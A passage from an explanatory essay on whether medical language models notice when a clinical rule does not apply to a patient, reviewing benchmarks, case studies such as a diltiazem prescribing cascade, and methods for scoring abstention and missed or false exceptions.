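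The models trained to reason chose the ends of the scale too often, and all ten models had trouble recognizing when a fact made no difference. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time. Llama 3 made the same mistake on the animal puzzles. The 90% rate would probably be lower for random entries in a patient's record, because people who write test questions tend to choose irrelevant facts that look relevant.

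Reasoning at length seems to have helped more on Bedi and colleagues' test than on the script concordance test. DeepSeek-R1 lost the fewest points when the right answer was missing, but it scored well below GPT-4o on script concordance. Long reasoning can help a model rule out options one by one. When the right response is that a fact changes little, though, it may give the model more chances to find a reason the fact matters. This is not inevitable, since o3 also reasons at length and came first on script concordance.

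Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard because experts can be wrong about how much a fact matters. The test also measures whether a model's judgments are as strong as the experts', so a model that always exaggerates could score poorly and still reach the right diagnosis. All these models are now old. Medmarks includes the public script concordance questions, but it again presents individual models' scores in its heat map.

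### From guideline questions to laboratory reports

Med Evidence Bench, released in November 2026, tests more recent systems and covers both knowledge and its use. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,536 items, which doctors wrote in Chinese at three levels. The ten systems tested were eight general models and two medical ones.

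| Level | What the system receives | Items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a guideline's recommendation | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized cases | A stated clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Laboratory records | A real patient's full laboratory report and a little background, with no clinical problem stated | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

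For each case, the doctors listed what a good response should contain and weighted each element. A system's score is the share of available points it earned, and a response with a safety-critical error earned no points for that case. An automated grader applied these lists. On a sample of the laboratory cases, it agreed with the majority of three doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

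Even the weakest system answered 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. The other two levels test different abilities. In a standardized case, the system has to apply a rule to a problem that somebody has already identified. In a laboratory case, it first has to notice the problem, which Zhao and colleagues call "evidence activation". The laboratory case is much closer to the position of a doctor whose patient may be an exception, because the report doesn't indicate which results matter.

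For the laboratory cases, Zhao and colleagues also scored six stages separately.

| Stage | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant results | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculating indices or corrected values | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Matching the pattern to medical evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
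| Avoiding listed safety-critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

One case, on fatty liver disease, shows why the calculation stage matters. A blood test reports liver enzymes and the platelet count separately, but a doctor can combine them with the patient's age in an index called FIB-4 to judge the risk of liver scarring. A system that correctly identifies the raised enzymes but does not calculate the index still cannot assign the patient to a risk group.

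Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the fall from 0.98 to 0.45 or less as a measure of how much harder the later levels are. The levels differ in format, in how the doctors awarded points and in how much information the systems received. Only the guideline questions in Med Evidence Bench have answer choices. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions with and without answer choices, and removing the choices cut accuracy by 31.3 percentage points.

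The lowest stage scores, those for matching evidence, also need careful interpretation. To earn these points, a response had to state the relevant rule and name a source, most often a Chinese guideline. The prompts did not ask for sources, so a system could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. This explains how every system could score higher on applying evidence than on matching it, even though matching should come first. Matching accounts for about a third of the criteria that could earn points in the laboratory cases, so the low matching scores probably reduced the overall scores considerably.

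Missing citations cannot explain the score of 0.160 for recommendations. Some sensible responses may have lost points because they recommended different steps from those on the doctors' list, or because they were short. When the researchers asked two of the models for longer responses, scores rose by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters. No doctors took the test under the same conditions, so it is hard to judge how low 0.160 is. Doctors who wrote one response to each report might also omit much of what the list requires.

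Results varied widely between systems and conditions, which the averages don't show. Eight of the ten systems did worse on laboratory records than on standardized cases, but OpenEvidence, a medical system designed to cite guidelines and other authoritative documents, did better on the records (0.447 against 0.363). All ten systems scored between 0.667 and 0.861 on acute pancreatitis, but between 0.050 and 0.658 on one form of liver damage caused by drugs. These figures are rough because there are only a few cases of each condition, but the liver result is relevant because a drug that causes what looks like a disease is a common way for a patient to break the usual pattern.

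### A diuretic for another drug's side effect

In *Position*, an essay on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) tried OpenEvidence on a published case of this kind. An 87-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and heart failure had swollen feet and an unsteady walk. A recent scan showed her heart was pumping less strongly than before. She took five drugs, including diltiazem for her heart, furosemide (a diuretic, which makes the body pass more fluid) and potassium, but often not as prescribed.

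OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide for the swelling and two additional drugs for heart failure, and labeled the plan "guideline-directed". Swelling is a familiar sign of heart failure, and diuretics are the usual treatment, so the plan follows a generally sound rule.

Her doctor recognized a different sequence of events:

1. Diltiazem can cause swelling in the feet, and in this patient it had.
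2. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, as if it came from her illness.
3. Furosemide makes the body lose potassium, which had worsened her potassium deficiency.

Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which one drug's side effect leads to a prescription for another. The doctor replaced diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide and switched a third drug from a twice-daily version to a once-daily one. Kaul and Khurshid report that this successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling. Two OpenAI products for medical use, ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare, also missed the cascade, although both recognized that her difficulty taking her medicines was important.

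The decisive fact in this case was one line in a list of medicines, and nothing marked it as more important than the others. This makes the case a more realistic test of spotting exceptions than the case of the patient with no brain.

A single case is weak evidence about which plan was better. The woman's heart had become weaker, so some of the swelling could have come from heart failure, and her doctor changed several things at once. Nobody knows how she would have done on the plan from OpenEvidence. The plan's clearer faults are that it did not consider a side effect as a possible cause and that it added drugs for someone who already struggled to take the ones she had. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to illustrate their argument, so it cannot show how often such tools miss a cascade.

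### Missing knowledge or failure to apply it

OpenEvidence either lacked the information that diltiazem can cause swelling, or had it and did not use it here. These two failures need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact needs better training data or a document that contains it. If the model already has the fact but does not connect it with the patient, another document may not help.

Failure to apply knowledge is the more likely explanation for the diltiazem case, because swelling is a well-known side effect of the drug and is listed in standard references. Kaul and Khurshid blame the reliance on guidelines, which recommend treatments for a condition but seldom cover problems caused by the order in which a patient received them. This would also explain why OpenEvidence missed the cascade despite having the highest score of any system for applying evidence in Med Evidence Bench, where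 the right answers come mainly from guidelines.

The mARC-QA questions support the same explanation more strongly, because any model that can pass a medical exam knows that a patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test built on pairs of similar cases with different diagnoses, gives some idea of how such failures happen. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms entirely in just over 35% of the cases where it stuck to the usual diagnosis despite evidence against it. In most of the others, it mentioned the symptoms but analysed them too little or explained them away.

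Kaul and Khurshid also describe an error caused by missing information. A 28-year-old woman had repeated attacks of pancreatitis and a variant in the CFTR gene, which is involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the attacks stopped. The right answer to a question about the drug's usefulness for her was therefore "effective, with low certainty". Gemini checked the question against the drug's official label, which covers only approved uses, and so accepted "ineffective" as correct.

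When Kaul and Khurshid attached the published report of the case, Gemini chose the right answer. The report practically contains that answer, so they also tried an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. With the same report attached, Gemini correctly answered that ivacaftor would not help, so it could evidently tell which patient the report applied to. The experiment covers only one drug, and the instructions told Gemini to rely on the label, so its first mistake may have come from following instructions as much as from lacking knowledge.

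Comparing recall questions with case questions usually doesn't rule out either explanation. Near-perfect recall in Med Evidence Bench shows that the systems knew 319 recommendations, but the laboratory cases may depend on other recommendations, because Zhao and colleagues did not match the levels by content. Some of the low scores could therefore come from gaps in knowledge that the recall questions did not test.

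A smaller study, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026), shows another difficulty. It tested three models and two doctors on 125 questions from China's licensing exam for prenatal ultrasound. The table shows the share of correct answers on three of the five question types.

| Question type | Chief physician | Attending physician | ChatGPT-5 | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
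|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (21 questions) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Single case descriptions (20) | 95% | 65% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Linked questions about a developing case (47) | 94% | 77% | 89% | 96% | 91% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but reason less well about cases. The second row fits this, but the third does not, because the models did very well on the linked questions, which also require reasoning about a case. The less experienced doctor scored about as low as the models on the single cases. With only 20 questions and one chief physician, the gap could also reflect a few unusually hard questions that the chief physician happened to get right.

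Bedi and colleagues' results are just as ambiguous. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, it remains unclear whether models lack logical reasoning or cannot apply it reliably. The most informative results come from cases that require knowledge so basic that a model must have it. These results show that at least the older models can fail to apply knowledge they have, but not what share of mistakes in ordinary medical cases this failure causes.

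### Whether trick questions exaggerate the problem

Someone who defends the models could reply that no hospital has patients like those in mARC-QA. The questions were written to exploit a suspected weakness, and a test made up entirely of unusual cases is a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong in practice. Models from the same period did well on more typical material. Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* discusses a study in which o1-preview outperformed doctors on some common clinical reasoning tasks. On mARC-QA, doctors outperformed the full version of o1, among other models.

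Both results can be true. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are exceptions, and accuracy on these matches the mARC-QA scores of 52% and 66%. The accuracy on ordinary cases is hypothetical.

| | Ordinary cases correct (of 950) | Exceptions correct (of 50) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 855 (90%) | 26 (52%) | 881 |
| Doctor | 817 (86%) | 33 (66%) | 850 |

The model makes 31 fewer mistakes than the doctor overall but gets seven more of the exceptions wrong. A hospital that looked only at the total would prefer the model, and for most patients that would be the right choice. But doctors could not use the total to work out which of the model's answers to distrust, and a patient with an unusual condition might reasonably prefer the doctor.

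The objection is correct about error rates, since a 52% score on mARC-QA does not mean that a model would be wrong about half of its patients. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore such tests, because an ordinary sample would contain too few exceptions to measure how well a model handles them. If 1,000 cases included 50 exceptions, and the model got 26 of them right and the doctor 33, chance could explain the difference.

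A stronger objection to mARC-QA is that many of its exceptions are unlike the ones doctors meet. A model could learn to recognize the exception when a patient has no brain and still overlook diltiazem in a list of medicines. This objection does not apply to the laboratory records in Med Evidence Bench, which come from real patients. But most of those patients were not chosen as exceptions to a rule, and a model may score low there because it omitted a calculation or did not name a guideline, rather than because it missed an exception.

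## How to test whether a model knows its knowledge does not apply

Suppose the 58-year-old man's record mentions very high cholesterol and a father who had a heart attack at 45, and a language model still tells him to rely on the 11%. That answer doesn't show what went wrong. The model may not have learned that risk scores are unsuitable for people with familial hypercholesterolaemia. It may have learned this but failed to connect it with the two entries in the record. Or it may have made the connection and given the usual answer anyway.

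An examiner can separate these failures with three requests:

- To test knowledge, ask whether the score suits people with familial hypercholesterolaemia.
- To test noticing, supply the whole record and ask whether anything in it casts doubt on the score.
- To test the response, supply the whole record and ask only whether the man should take a statin.

Each request needs its own conversation, because an earlier question can act as a hint. If the man's record includes a confirmed diagnosis, the model should answer that he is at high risk whatever his score. If the record only raises a suspicion, the model should ask about his relatives or suggest a test. It should abstain from making a prediction only when no available information would settle the matter.

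Models seem able to detect that their knowledge does not apply without responding accordingly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), researchers could recover the answer supported by the evidence from a model's internal activity, even when its yes-or-no output was weak or misleading. The gap between internal activity and output was largest when the evidence contradicted common sense, as it usually does in an exception. But a model does not necessarily use a signal that researchers can extract, and this one did not work as a switch for the final answer.

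### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

A model that gets an unusual case right may have responded to the decisive fact or to something else. A paired test checks this by presenting the case again with one fact changed. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 100 sets of three cases from clinical guidelines. Each set has an original case, a variant with a changed fact that alters the recommended action, and a variant with a changed fact that does not. The models received each version separately, with the guideline passage and all the patient information they needed.

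The researchers used these cases to evaluate a training method. They turned 2,793 guideline recommendations into small computer programs, ran them on invented patients, then changed one fact about each patient and ran them again. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the resulting questions and answers to produce MedGuideX, a small medical model. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the same questions, but with answers that another language model had written from the guidelines. The test used guidelines that were not in the training data.

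| Correct out of 100 | Qwen3.5-9B | Trained on written answers | MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 66 | 72 | 74 |
| Variant with the same action | 61 | 67 | 70 |
| Variant with a different action | 49 | 54 | 61 |
| Original and same-action variant | 47 | 52 | 59 |
| Original and different-action variant | 35 | 41 | 51 |

The paired scores are much lower than the scores for single cases. MedGuideX answered 74 original cases correctly, but it got 23 of these wrong when a changed fact called for a different action. It answered all three versions correctly in at least 36 sets and at most 51. These figures don't show whether it kept its old answer in the 23 failures or switched to another wrong one.

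MedGuideX does not seem to have learned to change its answer whenever a fact changes. This was a risk because Shen and colleagues kept only training examples in which the action changed, but MedGuideX also did better than the base model on pairs where the action stayed the same. With only 100 sets, luck could explain part of its lead over the model trained on written answers.

Giving the model the guideline means it doesn't need to know the rule already, so the test mainly measures whether it applies the rule correctly. The relevant facts are easy to notice, because the cases were written around the facts that the guideline mentions. An examiner could test knowledge by running the same cases without the guideline, or test noticing by hiding the decisive fact among a hundred other entries.

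A test can also keep the facts fixed and change the question. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that contain identical evidence but ask about different causal effects, only one of which the evidence bears on. For example, similar past trends in mathematics scores at two groups of schools help to justify comparing their later mathematics scores, but may do little to justify comparing them on another outcome. A pair counts as correct only if the model's answer changes with the question. The same design would suit clinical trials, with two prompts that describe the same trial but ask about different patients, only one of whom resembles the participants.

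### Scoring missed and false exceptions

A test must count ordinary cases wrongly flagged as exceptions as well as missed exceptions, because a model that always warns "this may not apply to you" never misses an exception. The table shows this with 100 pairs, each made up of one exception and one ordinary case. A pair is right only if the model flags the exception and not the ordinary case.

| Behaviour | Exceptions flagged | Ordinary cases flagged | Pairs right |
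|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags half of all cases at random | 50 | 50 | about 25 |
| Flags selectively | 70 | 10 | 60–70 |

The selective model gets 60 pairs right if all 10 of its false flags fall in pairs whose exception it caught, and 70 if they all fall in the other 30 pairs. The random model gets about 25 pairs right by chance, so a report should give the two error rates as well as the paired score.

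Two models can be equally accurate but have opposite faults. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models data showing that a drink was either good or bad for health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases. Both were right in two of the four, but GPT-4o's answer changed with the name, which was irrelevant, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed the same even when the data reversed.

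Exceptions are much rarer among real patients than in a paired test. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn that if 5% of medical notes mention a condition, a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. They suggest balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right. The selective model would score 80% on this measure, while a model that always or never flags an exception would score 50%.

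A model with good balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms when exceptions are rare. In the paired test, 70 of the selective model's 80 flags are correct. At the same rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 50 are exceptions, it would flag 35 exceptions and 95 ordinary patients, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. This may be acceptable if a flag leads to one more question, but not if it leads the model to overrule a sound guideline.

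### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer. It combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The questions cover six situations, such as false premises, outdated knowledge and missing details. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given.

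The researchers tested 20 models and focused on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both the reasoning models and the models they were built from.

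The comparison of reasoning models is informative because the models in each pair share the same underlying model, but there were only two pairs, and both are now old. Kirichenko and colleagues also used a small language model to judge whether each answer was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. They paid less attention to needless abstention because precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable, so it could be much lower on questions from ordinary users.

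*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) varied whether medical exam questions were missing key details and whether they offered abstaining as an option. Adding the option raised the models' uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Part of the increase may be mechanical, since the researchers measured uncertainty by the number of answers in a conformal prediction set, and the option adds one more answer that the set can include. Still, the result suggests that whether a model abstains depends heavily on the question's format, and that leaving out the option pushes the model to pick an answer.

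Newer models also answer some questions they should not. Afrasyab removed the patient's description from 100 exam questions and added an option for "not enough information". Claude Opus 4.8 still picked a medical answer 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 17%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15% and Grok 4.3 10%. On a second set of exam questions, the rates were 86% to 92%, but many of those questions were short enough to answer without the description. Removing information does not always make a question unanswerable, so someone has to check whether each question can still be answered.

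Afrasyab also deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four language models judged the responses, and by their average vote Claude Opus 4.8 answered overconfidently about 8% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 32%. The test did not measure unnecessary caution on the complete messages, so a model that hedged every answer would have done very well.

A doctor who lacks a fact usually looks for it. *KnowGuard* (2025) uses cases that unfold over several rounds to test a system that searches a network of medical knowledge before deciding whether to abstain. It scores both accuracy and efficiency, so a system is penalized if it keeps investigating when it already has enough information.

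### Where the right answers come from

A test of exceptions needs a reliable way to decide which cases are exceptions. Expert judgement is the usual choice, but experts disagree. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the responses in Afrasyab's test. One thought that 52% handled the missing information properly, the other thought 70% did, and they agreed on 37 of the 50. Using language models as judges does not solve this problem. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, who rejected about a quarter of the responses they had unanimously approved. GPT-5.5 found overconfidence in 14% of its own answers, while the other three judges found it in 30%.

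A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote both the cases and the right answers in the MedGuideX test. A medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 of its grades for the models' reasoning, but did not check the recommended actions themselves. Guidelines are easy to misread where they make exceptions. Shen and colleagues found such a mistake in one of their training programs. The guideline calls for collecting a child's urine with a catheter if a reliable clean sample is unavailable, but the program could recommend both methods at once.

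Outcomes for a group of patients can show whether a rule suits that group without relying on anyone's opinion, though one patient's outcome can't show whether the rule suited that patient. The PREVENT score underestimated risk in people with rheumatoid arthritis, so an examiner could write two otherwise identical cases, one in which the patient has that disease and one in which the patient has a condition for which the score is accurate. This method works only for exceptions common enough to have their own statistics, which excludes most broken-leg cases.

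Published case reports cover rarer exceptions and often describe what happened after treatment. McKinney and colleagues warn that a model may have seen such reports in training. They also warn against including information from later in the patient's care because it may reveal the diagnosis, as a mention of antibiotics might in a sepsis case.

Researchers who simulate a population write its causal model, so they can calculate the right answer. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates failing systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards. A language model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. The researchers assign the controls' effects at random, so a model cannot rely on general knowledge of greenhouses.

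In some of these systems, a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, so the repair must depend on a measured marker. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired none of 60 such systems, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired none in 18 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra repaired one in 18. Most of these failures may have occurred because the models had to fix two things at once. Each system also had a second fault, and the same models repaired only 0% to 6% of systems with two faults and no subgroup. Systems with a subgroup and no second fault would better test whether the models can find exceptions to a treatment rule.

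### The missing test of transportability

No published test appears to require a language model to judge from a selection diagram whether a finding can be carried to the target population. The closest is a test by Du and colleagues, which consists of 15 challenges based on simulated data. One of its six categories covers changes of population, time and setting. Each challenge has five versions, ranging from detailed guidance to no hints, which makes 75 questions. A model that succeeds only with guidance can apply the method but does not recognize when the method is needed.

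The ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, did worst on questions about changes of setting and about effects that work through an intermediate variable. Their scores improved when they could write code to analyse the data. A model can use code to adjust an estimate for age, but cannot work out why two populations differ from the data alone.

A proper test of transportability could take its correct answers from the algorithm by Bareinboim and Pearl. The language-skill example provides two questions with the same survey figures but different answers, depending on whether the *S* points at language skill or at age. A third version could add an *S* pointing at eye colour, which should not change the answer.

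Effects that Bareinboim and Pearl call trivially transportable would need separate scoring. These effects can be calculated from the target population's own records, without any trial, so a model could correctly answer "yes" without considering how the populations differ.

This test would tell the model where to put the *S*, but working that out is the harder part of a doctor's problem. An examiner could instead describe the two cities in words and have the model draw the diagram, but experts would then have to judge the diagram, and they may disagree. A related benchmark avoids this by using invented scenes with a hidden causal graph. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents*, one of the benchmark's tasks is to decide whether a treatment effect can be estimated at all, and for some of its questions no confident answer is justified.

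### Do medical benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Even a carefully scored test may not predict how a model will handle real patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should have to show that a test does predict this. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who came up with the broken-leg example, introduced the idea with Lee Cronbach in 1955.

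Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public tests built from medical exams. Decades of research support using these exams to assess people, but Alaa and colleagues see no reason to assume that a score means the same for a language model. They propose matching exam cases with similar patients in hospital records, then checking whether a model's accuracy on the exam predicts its accuracy on the patients.

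This is a good way to validate a test of ordinary diagnosis, but it works less well for exceptions. If a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for heart failure, the record will list heart failure as the diagnosis. A model that recognizes the side effect would then lose points. Doctors would have to review the records again before they could be used to validate a test of exceptions.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that better benchmarks can close only part of the gap between test scores and practice. The paper reanalyses a trial in which language models identified the patient's condition 95% of the time when they received a complete description written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% when members of the public wrote the descriptions, and to 64% when the information came out over several messages.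 People who used the models and then made their own decisions were right only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

Raman and colleagues conclude that a more realistic benchmark could capture the first 31 points of this fall, but that measuring the other 30 requires studies of how people act on advice. They acknowledge that this split is approximate, because relaxing the assumptions in a different order can change it. They also calculated the 30 points by subtraction, so that figure includes the effects of any other differences between the trial and the benchmark.

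Their remedy is a "BenchmarkCard", on which designers state their benchmark's assumptions. Anyone planning to use a model can then compare those assumptions with their own setting. The table applies some of the card's questions to the MedGuideX test.

| Question | MedGuideX test | A patient seeking advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case? | GPT-6.1 Sol | The patient |
| Is the information complete? | Yes, and the guideline is attached | Often not |
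| How many messages are there? | One | Usually several |
| Who decides what to do? | The model | The patient or a doctor |
| What counts as success? | Agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol | Better health |

A defender of benchmarks could reply that they are cheap and quick, and that a model may be obsolete before a trial of it ends. Neither paper proposes abandoning them. Alaa and colleagues credit benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning, and Raman and colleagues would start with a benchmark and then test its most important assumptions one at a time. This order seems right, since a model that fails when given the guideline and every relevant fact is unlikely to do better with less information. However, a designer may not think to list the assumption that fails.

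McKinney and colleagues describe running a model in a hospital without showing its output to staff, which is a useful step between a benchmark and a randomized trial. This would soon show how often the model flags ordinary patients. Among 1,000 patients with 50 exceptions, a false-flag rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2 points. A catch rate of 70% would have a margin of about 13 points, because it would be based on only the 50 exceptions. Doctors would also have to examine the patients the model didn't flag to find the exceptions it missed.
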